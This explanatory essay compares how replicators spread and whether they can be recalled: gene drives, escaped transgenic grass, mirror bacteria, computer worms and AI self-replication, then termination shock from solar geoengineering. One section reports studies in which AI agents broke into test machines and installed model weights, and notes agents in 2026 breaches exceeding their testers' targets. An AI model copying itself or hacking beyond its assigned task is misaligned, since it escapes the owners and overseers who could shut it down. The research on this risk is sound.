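The harm from an ordinary pollutant grows roughly in line with the amount released, so cleaning up 99 percent of a spill removes most of the problem. If the thing released can copy itself, the amount mainly affects how soon the harm arrives, and removing 99 percent may only delay it.

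### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, $R$, for the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The idea works equally well for a gene, a weed or a computer worm if $R$ is the average number of successors that one copy leaves in the next generation. Starting from $N_0$ copies, the expected number after $t$ generations is

$$N_t = N_0 R^t,$$

as long as there is still room to grow. If $R$ is below 1, the copies die out. At $R = 0.5$, a million copies dwindle to about one in 20 generations. If $R$ is above 1, they multiply until they run short of hosts, food or space. At $R = 2$, releasing ten times as many copies at the start speeds things up by only three or four generations, and a clean-up that removes 99 percent of them buys fewer than seven.

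Luck helps when copies are rare, because a mosquito may get eaten before it breeds. In one standard model, in which the number of successors follows a geometric distribution, the line from a single copy dies out with probability $1/R$ when $R$ is above 1. For $n$ separate copies, the chance that every line dies out is

$$(1/R)^n.$$

At $R = 2$, the line descended from one missed copy has an even chance of dying out. If the crew misses ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. A clean-up therefore has to find nearly every copy or change the surroundings so that $R$ falls below 1.

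The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that changing the surroundings can work. In a population with no immunity, each patient infected an average of $R_0$ others, perhaps five. If a fraction $v$ of people are immune, that number falls to $R_0(1-v)$, so the disease dies out once $v$ exceeds $1 - 1/R_0$, or 80 percent if $R_0$ is five. In the later years of the campaign, health workers often stopped the disease with lower coverage by isolating each patient and vaccinating everyone nearby. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

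Eradicating smallpox didn't require destroying every virus particle, but smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only people, its rash was hard to miss, and the vaccine gave long protection. Few other replicators are vulnerable in all three ways.

### Ordinary engineered genes

An engineered gene in a plant or animal normally passes to half of the offspring, like any other gene. If it neither helps nor harms its carrier, its $R$ is 1, so a gene that starts at 1 percent of the population stays near 1 percent, apart from chance. If carriers leave 5 percent fewer offspring, the gene's share of the population falls to a tenth of its starting level in about 45 generations. A gene that helps its carriers will spread, and whether it helps can depend on what nearby farmers do.

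Creeping bentgrass in Oregon shows how hard such a gene can be to remove once it escapes. The Scotts Company, which sells lawn products, had developed a variety for golf courses that survived the weedkiller glyphosate, and growers planted about 160 hectares of it in 2002. Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2004 that its pollen had fertilised test plants up to 21 kilometres away. Production ended and crews tried to remove the escaped plants, but when María Zapiola and colleagues tested 585 bentgrass plants in the area in 2006, 62 percent were resistant. The grass is perennial, spreads by runners as well as seed, and has an advantage wherever people spray glyphosate, as they do along irrigation ditches. The effect may well be permanent, but the loss so far has been modest, a costly nuisance to farmers and irrigation districts.

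StarLink maize, by contrast, could not keep spreading on its own. American regulators had approved it in 1998 for animal feed only, because it contained an insect-killing protein that was slow to digest and might cause allergies. In September 2000 campaigners reported finding it in taco shells, and food companies recalled some 300 products. It had reached much of the food supply even though it was grown on less than 1 percent of the country's maize land. But maize depends on farmers to sow it, and most American growers buy new seed every year. Once the company withdrew the seed, $R$ was far below 1, and by 2008 the EPA considered the protein nearly gone from the food supply. Federal investigators tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence of an allergy to it.

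Regulators could recall the maize because it couldn't get along without people. The recall was still expensive, and it took years.

### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. A modern drive contains the gene for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and a short guide that directs it to one place in the genome. In an animal with the drive on one chromosome, Cas9 cuts the matching place on the other. The cell then repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome. If this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

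Let $q$ be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population, and let $c$ be the conversion rate, the fraction of ordinary copies in one-drive parents that the drive replaces. If mating is random, a fraction $q^2$ of animals carry two drive copies and always pass one on. A fraction $2q(1-q)$ carry one copy, and pass it on with probability $(1+c)/2$ instead of one half. With no fitness cost, the frequency in the next generation is

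$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\frac{1+c}{2} = q + cq(1-q).$$

An ordinary neutral gene has $c = 0$, so its frequency stays the same ($q' = q$). In the table, both genes start at a frequency of 1 percent, and the drive has a conversion rate of 0.9.

| Generation | Gene drive | Ordinary neutral gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 1% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 1% |
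| 6 | 37.3% | 1% |
| 7 | 58.4% | 1% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 1% |

The drive's frequency passes 50 percent in the seventh generation, when about 83 percent of the animals carry at least one copy. Starting at 0.1 percent instead would delay this by fewer than four generations.

Most drives also burden their carriers. If each carrier leaves only a fraction $f$ as many offspring as a normal animal, a rare drive has

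$$R \approx f(1+c),$$

and it spreads if this is more than 1. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the same condition and report conversion rates between 0.37 and 0.99 for the drives that researchers had built. At 0.9, a drive can spread even if its carriers lose almost half their offspring. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that did so much damage.

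Resistance limits a gene drive's spread more than the drive's harm to its carriers does. Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends directly instead of copying the drive, usually changing a few letters of DNA. The guide then no longer matches the site, so the drive can't cut there again. If the altered gene still works, its carriers have more offspring than animals with the drive, and it replaces the drive. This happened to an early drive aimed at a fertility gene in *Anopheles gambiae*, the main malaria mosquito in Africa. According to *Second WIN International Conference*, a meeting report on mosquito control, the drive spread as predicted for four generations, but the caged population had begun losing it by the eighth.

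Some researchers concluded that resistance would keep escaped drives from spreading far. Noble and colleagues tested this with simulations of "alteration" drives, which change a population without shrinking it. They released 15 animals with two drive copies each into a population of 500, assumed a 10 percent fitness cost, and let resistance arise freely. Even at a conversion rate of 0.15, the release permanently altered most of the population on average, through the drive itself or the resistant mutations it left behind. At a rate of 0.5, releasing ten animals was nearly certain to start an invasion. When they linked five small populations, one migrant every two generations made escape almost inevitable. More than half the population had to be resistant beforehand to keep the drive's average peak below 10 percent.

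So a gene drive can spread by accident even if resistance eventually stops it. But the simulations leave out much of ecology, and they don't cover drives meant to wipe out a population, which may kill off their hosts before spreading to neighboring populations. The paper considered most laboratory drives unlikely to cause ecological change even if they spread. It expressed more concern about the loss of public trust in a tool against malaria.

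### The *doublesex* cage trials

To get around resistance, researchers at Imperial College London targeted a stretch of DNA that can hardly change without harming the mosquito. It lies in *doublesex*, a gene that helps determine sex, and is nearly identical across related mosquito species. Males with a drive inserted there remain fertile. Females with one copy can still breed, but females with two develop partly as males, cannot bite, and lay no eggs.

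Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, put the gene drive into two cages of 600 mosquitoes at a starting frequency of 12.5 percent. Males with one copy passed it to about 96 percent of their offspring and females to over 99 percent. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, carriers stayed at around 65 to 70 percent for several generations, then reached 100 percent in generation 11, and the population collapsed in generation 12. The team found a few mutations at the target, but none seemed to leave a working gene.

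Mosquitoes in small cages don't have to search for food or mates, and those in each generation are all the same age. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in indoor cages of 4.7 cubic metres, with mosquitoes of mixed ages and room for more natural mating. In 245 to 311 days, the drive eliminated all four populations that received it, while two control populations kept breeding. The team again found no functional resistance.

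Egg numbers in those cages changed little for months. They fell clearly only after the drive had spread to more than 90 percent of gene copies, when almost no ordinary population was left to protect. A monitoring programme would therefore have to look for the drive's DNA rather than rely on mosquito numbers.

These trials are strong evidence that the drive works, but weaker evidence about resistance in the wild. A mutation that occurs once in a million cuts will probably never appear in a cage of 600 insects, but it might appear every season in a wild population. Kyrou and colleagues said they could not call the target resistance-proof. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

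Permanent removal would also be the purpose of such a release. Malaria kills over half a million people a year, according to *A confinable female-lethal population suppression system in the malaria vector, Anopheles gambiae* (Smidler, Pai and colleagues, 2023). If a drive ended malaria, most people would consider the drive's persistence a benefit. Irreversibility is a reason for fear when the drive does something unexpected or reaches a place where people want the species to stay. For example, the brushtail possum is a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia. New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would get rid of its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) warned about the accidental spread of drives built for such a purpose.

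### Calling back a gene drive

Biologists have proposed countering a harmful gene drive with another engineered gene. *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) modelled this approach, with rather discouraging results.

A reversal drive carries guides that target the harmful drive but has no Cas9 gene of its own, so it works only in animals that also carry the harmful drive. In the model, releasing it tends to start a cycle rather than eliminate the harmful drive. The harmful drive converts the ordinary gene, the reversal drive converts the harmful one, and the ordinary gene outbreeds the reversal drive because it places no burden on the animals that carry it. All three may then persist indefinitely in a stable mixture. A release as large as the existing population can work less well than a small one, because it takes the population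 straight to this mixture. A small release lets the harmful drive rise first and then crash to such low numbers that it may die out by chance. A far larger release might eliminate the harmful drive directly, if people could breed enough animals.

An immunising reversal drive carries its own Cas9 gene and targets both the harmful drive and the ordinary gene. It is much more likely to remove the harmful drive, but it also removes the original gene and leaves Cas9 in the population. If resistant mutations arise, they eventually replace the immunising drive, but they don't restore the original gene. A third option is to release animals with an engineered version of the target gene that the drive can't cut. According to *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?*, this results in an entirely resistant population.

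Whether the harm counts as recoverable depends on what people want to recover. Any of these may be an adequate repair if they want the mosquitoes to survive and behave as before, but none reliably restores the original genome.

Cage experiments are somewhat more encouraging about stopping a drive early. One countermeasure is a mosquito that makes a Cas9-blocking protein. The review *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* describes a trial in which such mosquitoes kept caged populations alive, while populations with only the drive crashed after six generations. The drive and its blocker reached a balance, so the drive did not disappear. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* reports similar success in larger cages with mosquitoes of different ages. Anyone trying to stop a drive in the wild would have to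 notice it in time, have the blocking strain ready, and get permission to release that strain in every country the drive had reached.

Building a limit into the drive beforehand is more promising. A split drive keeps Cas9 and its guide in separate places in the genome, so only one of them copies itself, and it stops spreading when the other becomes rare. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each driving the next, and natural selection removes them one after another from the bottom of the chain. Smidler and colleagues built a two-part system in *Anopheles gambiae* that disrupts a gene females need.

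Other gene drives spread only once they are common. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, assessed drives that disrupt an essential gene while carrying a working replacement for it. Some of these have a threshold frequency, below which $R$ is less than 1. If a few animals carrying such a drive strayed into a neighbouring valley, the drive would die out there, and releasing enough ordinary animals could bring its frequency back under the threshold in the target population. These drives need a larger and more expensive release, which gives people who want to clear malaria from a continent a reason to prefer the kind that spreads by itself.

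### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

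Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The group argued that both would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because its molecules are reversed. It might therefore grow inside people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through soil and water with few natural enemies. The group thought that building one would take at least a decade and a large investment.

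Some chemists later considered the danger remote and worried that alarm would hold back work on mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which could make useful drugs. The 2024 group had no objection to that work, and meetings in 2025 were largely about where to set limits on research. The main biological objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most natural food has the wrong handedness for it. The group had considered this and replied that some bacteria can live on nutrients with no handedness, such as glycerol.

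K-12 failed to overcome some of the barriers that keep a gut bacterium from causing an epidemic. Several of those barriers might not exist for a mirror bacterium, which would leave a shortage of food as the main limit on its spread. That shortage would have to keep $R$ below 1 in every habitat the bacterium reached, since it could persist if it could grow in even one pond. The evidence is indirect, and the obvious direct test would require making a mirror bacterium, but researchers can still learn a good deal by exposing immune cells to harmless mirror molecules.

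### Two computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May 2017 and reached over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted British hospitals, which cancelled thousands of appointments. On the day it appeared, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, and it turned out that the worm stopped whenever it got an answer. New infections dropped sharply within hours.

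By activating WannaCry's kill switch, Hutchins reduced the worm's reproduction number, $R$, almost everywhere at once, which no biologist could do to a mosquito. Computers that had installed Microsoft's update from two months earlier were already immune. Variants without the kill switch kept circulating, however, and one halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, had no such switch. It infected millions of machines, which checked constantly changing web addresses for instructions. A group of companies and researchers took control of those addresses, so the worm's makers could no longer use it. But Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, though the makers had long since abandoned the worm. They also found little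 sign that national clean-up programmes had made a difference. Most owners didn't know that anything was wrong and had little reason to check.

### What a self-copying AI model would need

The worms WannaCry and Conficker could only follow instructions their programmers had written. An AI agent that spread in the same way might also solve problems it hadn't met before. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a system as self-replicating if, without human supervision, it deploys a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including its weights, its software and everything needed to run them.

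Such an agent would need to get hold of the weights, which is easy only for an open-weight model. It would also need enough computing power to run them, money to rent that power or the ability to steal it, and enough concealment for the copy to last until it has made another. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides the problem in a similar way. In its first results, none of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but all could do parts of the job. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms require and to keep a copy running for long.

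On 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them alive. AISI added that the tasks were simplified and that success in the real world was unlikely at the time. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously, but that finding predates the breaches of 2026, in which agents went well beyond the targets their testers had set.

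Scores on separate skills overstate the chance of doing everything in sequence. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 60 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four about 13 percent of the time. That sounds like a failure, but $R$ depends on how often a copy can try. If each copy makes $n$ attempts before someone shuts it down and succeeds with probability $p$, then

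$$R = np.$$

At a 13 percent success rate, eight attempts are enough to bring $R$ above 1 if failures are random. If the model always fails at the same identity check, trying again won't help. Even so, a low success rate per attempt isn't very reassuring unless defenders also find copies quickly, and the benchmark doesn't measure how quickly they would.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a Californian AI safety group, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested more of the sequence at once than earlier experiments had. AI agents had to break into another computer in a controlled network and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4 and none for GPT-5, from the previous generation. The two newer models installed the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B,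 rather than their own. Qwen succeeded in 19 percent of attempts with its own weights. In one demonstration the copy broke into another machine and installed a further copy there, and the chain continued for three steps.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, took this as a sign that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was less impressed. He compared the test machines, which had deliberate weaknesses, to "soft jelly", and thought it would be very hard to miss each new copy sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network. The experiment shows that a model can complete the whole cycle, but it can't show that $R$ would exceed 1 among real computers with people watching them.

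O'Reilly's objections have since weakened a little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, but the task involved no self-copying and the network had no human defenders on duty. His point about file size applies less to small models, which the newest measurements cover.

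*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (October 2026), looked at models small enough to run on cheap household devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

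That forecast extrapolates from a trend, and the tests were easier than the real world. But if it holds, a runaway model would not need a data centre, whose owner could shut it down. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would take about two months to become a million. That is far slower than WannaCry, and it gives defenders time to respond if they notice the early copies.

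### What carries over from biology

The same arithmetic applies fully to software that copies itself. A small release can do as much as a large one, early growth is easy to overlook, and a clean-up that misses a few copies may have to start again. Conficker, like the bentgrass, lasted because it lived in places that hardly anyone inspected.

The comparison is much weaker for mutation. Organisms copy themselves imperfectly, which lets bacteria evolve resistance to drugs and mosquitoes evolve resistance to gene drives. A computer copies a file exactly. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce and evolve under selection, but also that selection lowers their mutation rate and that a model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own rate to zero. This may limit how far they evolve, but a capable agent doesn't need mutations to adapt. It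 can try another method when the first fails, whereas mosquitoes evolve resistance only over generations.

Software depends on people far more than wild organisms do. Every copy of an AI model runs on a machine that somebody owns, supplies with electricity and can disconnect, so it resembles maize, which needs farmers, more than bentgrass, which can spread in the wild. A manufacturer can also close the same security hole in millions of devices with one update if it still supports them, though makers of cheap devices often don't. An immunising gene drive is the closest biological equivalent to an update, but it would take many generations to spread and would itself be hard to recall.

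Repair is easier too. A technician can erase an infected computer and restore it from a backup exactly as it was, which no reversal drive can do for a mosquito population. But the technician can't erase copies that somebody has stored offline. A model on a disconnected hard drive makes no new copies, so its $R$ is zero, but its owner can start it up again ten years later. Similarly, one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep the smallpox virus in their freezers.

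## What happens when weather modification, geoengineering or AI is switched off

A harm can outlast the activity that caused it even if nothing reproduces. For example, a gas that breaks down slowly may stay in the air for decades after factories stop making it. Stopping an activity can also do damage if people have come to rely on it. Cloud seeding, solar geoengineering and today's AI services are all fairly easy to switch off, but the consequences are very different in each case.

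### How quickly a substance leaves the air

Suppose people add a substance to the air at a steady rate $E$, and each particle or molecule stays there for an average time $T$. The amount in the air, $A$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E - \frac{A}{T}.$$

This is roughly how water behaves in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. The level settles at $A = ET$, where the drain removes water as fast as the tap supplies it. If the additions stop when the amount is $A_0$, the amount left after time $t$ is

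$$A(t) = A_0\,e^{-t/T}.$$

About 37 percent of the material is still in the air one lifetime after a stop, and less than 1 percent after five lifetimes. The table gives the share remaining at three points after a stop.

| Substance | Lifetime | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver iodide in the lower air | about a week | none | none | none |
| Particles in the stratosphere | about 1 year | 37% | under 0.01% | none |
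| CFC-11 | about 52 years | 98% | 83% | 15% |
| CFC-12 | about 100 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Carbon dioxide | no single lifetime | 93% | 68% | 41% |

Published estimates of how long the particles stay in the stratosphere disagree. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives "five or ten years". *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses a lifetime of about one year, and SRM360's 2026 explainer, *What Is Termination Shock?*, gives one to two years for the particles to reach the ground. The shorter figures are better supported because they fit measurements taken after large volcanic eruptions. Part of the disagreement may be about what "lifetime" means, because with a one-year lifetime it takes about five years for nearly all the particles to go. The difference matters in an emergency because, with a five-year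 lifetime, 82 percent of the particles would still be up there a year after the last flight, and nobody would need to hurry to restart.

CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nearly all production had ended by 2010 under the Montreal Protocol. In 2022 an expert panel of the UN's environment and weather agencies projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. So the damage is recoverable, though few people who were adults when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 will live to see it close. Tracking the decline of CFCs has also helped to expose illegal production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, which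 suggested that somebody was making it again. Other researchers traced much of the new CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Several processes remove carbon dioxide at very different speeds, so it doesn't fit the one-box model. Plants and surface seawater absorb some of it within years, the deep ocean absorbs more over centuries, and reactions with rock remove more over many thousands of years. The percentages in the table come from Fortunat Joos and colleagues, who averaged the results of a range of carbon-cycle models in 2013. They found that roughly a quarter of a release would still be in the air after a thousand years. Ending emissions would prevent most further warming, but the temperature would not come back down within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

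### What cloud seeding can do

For decades nobody could say with confidence how much snow cloud seeding produced, because nobody knew how much would have fallen without it. In early 2017, the SNOWIE project avoided this problem in the mountains of Idaho by seeding clouds that were producing almost no snow. An aircraft released silver iodide as it flew back and forth across the wind, and radar then showed lines of snow in the same zigzag pattern, drifting downwind.

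In a 2020 study, Katja Friedrich and colleagues measured three of these cases by combining the radar images with readings from snow gauges. Twenty minutes of seeding produced snow equivalent to about 120,000 cubic metres of water, 86 minutes produced about 240,000, and 24 minutes on another day produced about 340,000. The amount of snow evidently depended more on the cloud than on how long it was seeded. The snow was spread thinly over a large area, and individual gauges recorded between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres of water.

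These measurements show that seeding can make snow, but the researchers had chosen clouds where the effect would stand out. It is much harder to measure in an ordinary storm. Suppose snowfall varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and seeding adds $\delta$ on average. Researchers who choose at random which storms to seed need roughly

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

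seeded storms, and as many unseeded ones, before the difference reaches two standard errors. If $\sigma$ is 50 percent of an average storm's snowfall and $\delta$ is 5 percent, that means 800 of each. Comparing the seeded mountains with unseeded ones nearby reduces the number, but it remains large. A randomised trial in Wyoming covered 118 cases over six winters and measured an increase of 3 percent, which could easily have been chance. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported estimates from zero to 20 percent.

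Harms are even harder to attribute, because a flood happens once and has no control group. Investigators have to rely on timing, distance and the amount of water involved.

The Guadalupe River in central Texas rose suddenly during the night on 4 July 2025, and flooding in the region killed more than 130 people. Many people online blamed Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company that had been working in the state. The company said it had seeded two clouds with about 70 grams of silver iodide on 2 July, more than 100 miles from the worst flooding, and had then suspended operations because the air was so moist. Meteorologists who looked into the accusation rejected it. The two clouds would have dissipated within hours, well before the storm formed, and the rain came from a mass of tropical moisture that included the remains of Tropical Storm Barry.

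The amounts of water support the same conclusion without relying on the company's word. A storm that drops 250 millimetres of rain on 1,000 square kilometres delivers 250 million cubic metres, over 700 times as much as the most productive flight in Idaho.

In June 1972 researchers seeded clouds near the Black Hills of South Dakota on the same day that a flash flood killed 238 people in and around Rapid City. Investigators concluded that the seeding had made no material difference. Unlike in Texas, though, the timing and distance did not rule it out as a cause, and survivors sued.

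Solar geoengineering would make such disputes worse, because the same haze would affect everyone on Earth. According to the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the climate varies so much naturally that it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence. Detecting it in a single region is harder than detecting it globally. A government might therefore blame the programme for a drought and demand an immediate stop, without being able to find out whether the programme had caused it.

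### How termination shock works

Stopping a programme early would do little harm. But suppose one starts when the world is 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and holds warming at that level for fifty years while carbon dioxide builds up. If this build-up would have added 0.2°C per decade, the world would have reached 2.5°C without the particles, so they are hiding 1°C of warming. In their economic study *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) call this hidden warming "ecological debt".

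Then the flights stop. Most of the particles are gone within about a year, but the carbon dioxide is still there. Sunlight returns to full strength, the land heats up first, and the oceans follow more slowly. If $G$ is the hidden warming, $r$ the rate at which the gases would have warmed the world anyway, and $\tau$ the time the climate takes to close about 63 percent of the gap, the warming after time $t$ is roughly

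$$\Delta T(t) = rt + G\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)*, compared 11 climate models and obtained an average $\tau$ of 6.3 years. With $G$ at 1°C and $r$ at 0.2°C per decade, the first decade brings

$$0.2 + 1 \times \left(1 - e^{-10/6.3}\right) \approx 1.0\,^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

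After geoengineering stopped, the planet would warm five times as fast as it would without geoengineering. If the programme had been offsetting 2°C of warming, temperatures would rise by about 1.8°C in the first decade. These figures are in line with earlier modelling. McCusker (2014) noted that published studies suggested warming of 1°C per decade or more after a stop, while ecosystems and societies may struggle with a few tenths of a degree per decade.

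In the simulations that Jones and colleagues compared, carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year for fifty years while modellers reduced sunlight to compensate, then restored it all at once. Over the next decade, the world warmed 4.1 times as fast, on average, as in matching runs without geoengineering, and global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. The models disagreed about the effect on plant growth. Real reflective particles would take about a year to fall, so the changes in the first months would be more gradual than in the simulations. The Royal Society expected the climate to be close to its state without geoengineering one to two decades after a halt, which is consistent with these results.

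People and wildlife would end up in roughly the climate they would have had without the programme, but with far less time to adjust. A farmer can change crops more easily over forty years than over ten. SRM360 cites a modelling study in which species had to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. A species that couldn't keep up might die out, and that loss would be permanent even though the particles had left the atmosphere.

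### Backups and a slow exit

Parker and Irvine criticised researchers for repeatedly modelling the worst case without asking how it might happen. They argued that a shock would happen only if a geoengineering programme was offsetting a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months.

Their threshold for "a lot" was a few tenths of a degree. They estimated that about half the eventual warming would arrive within a decade, so stopping geoengineering that had been offsetting 0.4°C could add 0.2°C per decade, roughly the peak rate in an optimistic emissions scenario. Jones and colleagues simulated a faster response, which would put the limit nearer 0.25°C. Under either limit, a government could test geoengineering on a modest scale and still abandon it safely.

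A larger programme could end gradually. If the extra warming were kept to 0.2°C per decade, the phase-out would take 50 years for each degree of warming the programme was hiding, or 75 years for 1.5°C. By comparison, *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026), which models the ending of several kinds of climate intervention, treats a phase-out over five years as a rapid stop. People now alive who chose a slow exit would therefore be committing their grandchildren to keep flying the aircraft until the phase-out ended.

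Operators would also have time to make repairs after an interruption. If the particles lasted a year on average, 98 percent of the haze would remain after a week, 92 percent after a month and more than half after eight months. The oceans would delay the warming further. SRM360 reports a study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by only 20 percent, and the cooling then recovered quickly. An earthquake that wrecked one air base, or a strike by pilots, would have little effect.

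Parker and Irvine argued that a solar geoengineering system would be hard to knock out completely. It would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, and other countries could keep spare ones. They assumed it would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, which several governments could afford. China or the United States alone could maintain the cooling for less than 1 percent of its national income, even if that income had fallen by 70 percent. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's income by 21 percent.

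Opponents could not easily end the programme either, since they would have to stop every country able to take it over. This makes a sudden stop unlikely, but it also means that a poor country that blamed the programme for its failed rains might have no way to end it. Parker and Irvine acknowledged this. They showed that people could build a resilient system but did not predict that it would happen, and they pointed out that societies sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as New Orleans did before Hurricane Katrina.

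### The double catastrophe

Backups are useful only if people are left to use them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a disaster that stops geoengineering flights and also destroys the means of restarting them.

In a scenario described by Baum and colleagues, a pandemic kills a large part of humanity and ends long-distance trade. The survivors live in scattered farming regions. As their fuel and fertiliser run out, harvests shrink and they return to working by hand, as people did for most of history. They might well manage in a stable climate, but the particles are falling out of the stratosphere and the temperature starts to rise by perhaps several degrees per decade. Farmers no longer know what to plant, because the climate scientists and their computers are gone. The right crop for the new conditions may grow only on another continent, and a few hot days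 at flowering time can ruin a harvest. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction in this scenario.

They called the scenario exploratory, said there was virtually no research on how a collapsed society would cope with rapid warming, and accepted that survivors might adapt and rebuild. If the first disaster were a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities might offset the warming for a time, though temperatures would fall sharply and then rise sharply. The first disaster would also have to be more destructive than either world war, because the United States and other industrial countries came through both with their factories intact.

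Parker and Irvine replied that farming and healthcare would also fail after such a disaster and make it worse, so geoengineering is not unique. That is true, but a society that already depends on modern farming does not become safer by adding another system whose loss would be disastrous. Backups also help less in a double catastrophe, because ten air bases are excellent protection when bases fail independently but very little against a plague that reaches all ten.

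Hartzmark and Shue's economic model assumed a 0.5 percent chance each year that a geoengineering programme would stop for good, which amounts to about 22 percent over fifty years and 39 percent over a century. They considered this rate pessimistic, because governments would have strong reasons to restart the flights. They also assumed that a stop would permanently reduce the economy's productivity, by 12.5 percent if carbon dioxide had reached 800 parts per million (it is now about 427). People in the model were still better off on average with geoengineering, because the cooling prevented decades of damage before much masked warming had built up. Geoengineering could leave them worse off if termination was very likely and damaging even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

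In their model, a society might also get stuck with geoengineering. Cooling reduces the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, so the best carbon tax is lower, people burn more fuel, and more carbon dioxide accumulates. The rewards for inventing ways to remove it also fall. In the main version of the model, geoengineering delayed research on removal until the concentration reached 706 parts per million. Even a breakthrough would not guarantee that society could stop geoengineering safely, because removal would have to offset new emissions as well as reduce the carbon dioxide already in the air.

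This is useful evidence about lock-in but weaker evidence about the worst case. A loss of 12.5 percent is a severe permanent recession, whereas Baum and colleagues worried about famine among people who had already lost almost everything. How much weight to give a small chance of such a famine depends on values as well as on the climate.

### When stopping costs too much

Solar geoengineering is physically one of the most reversible proposed ways to alter the planet. But after fifty years of use, it might be irreversible in practice because the people in charge could not accept the consequences of stopping.

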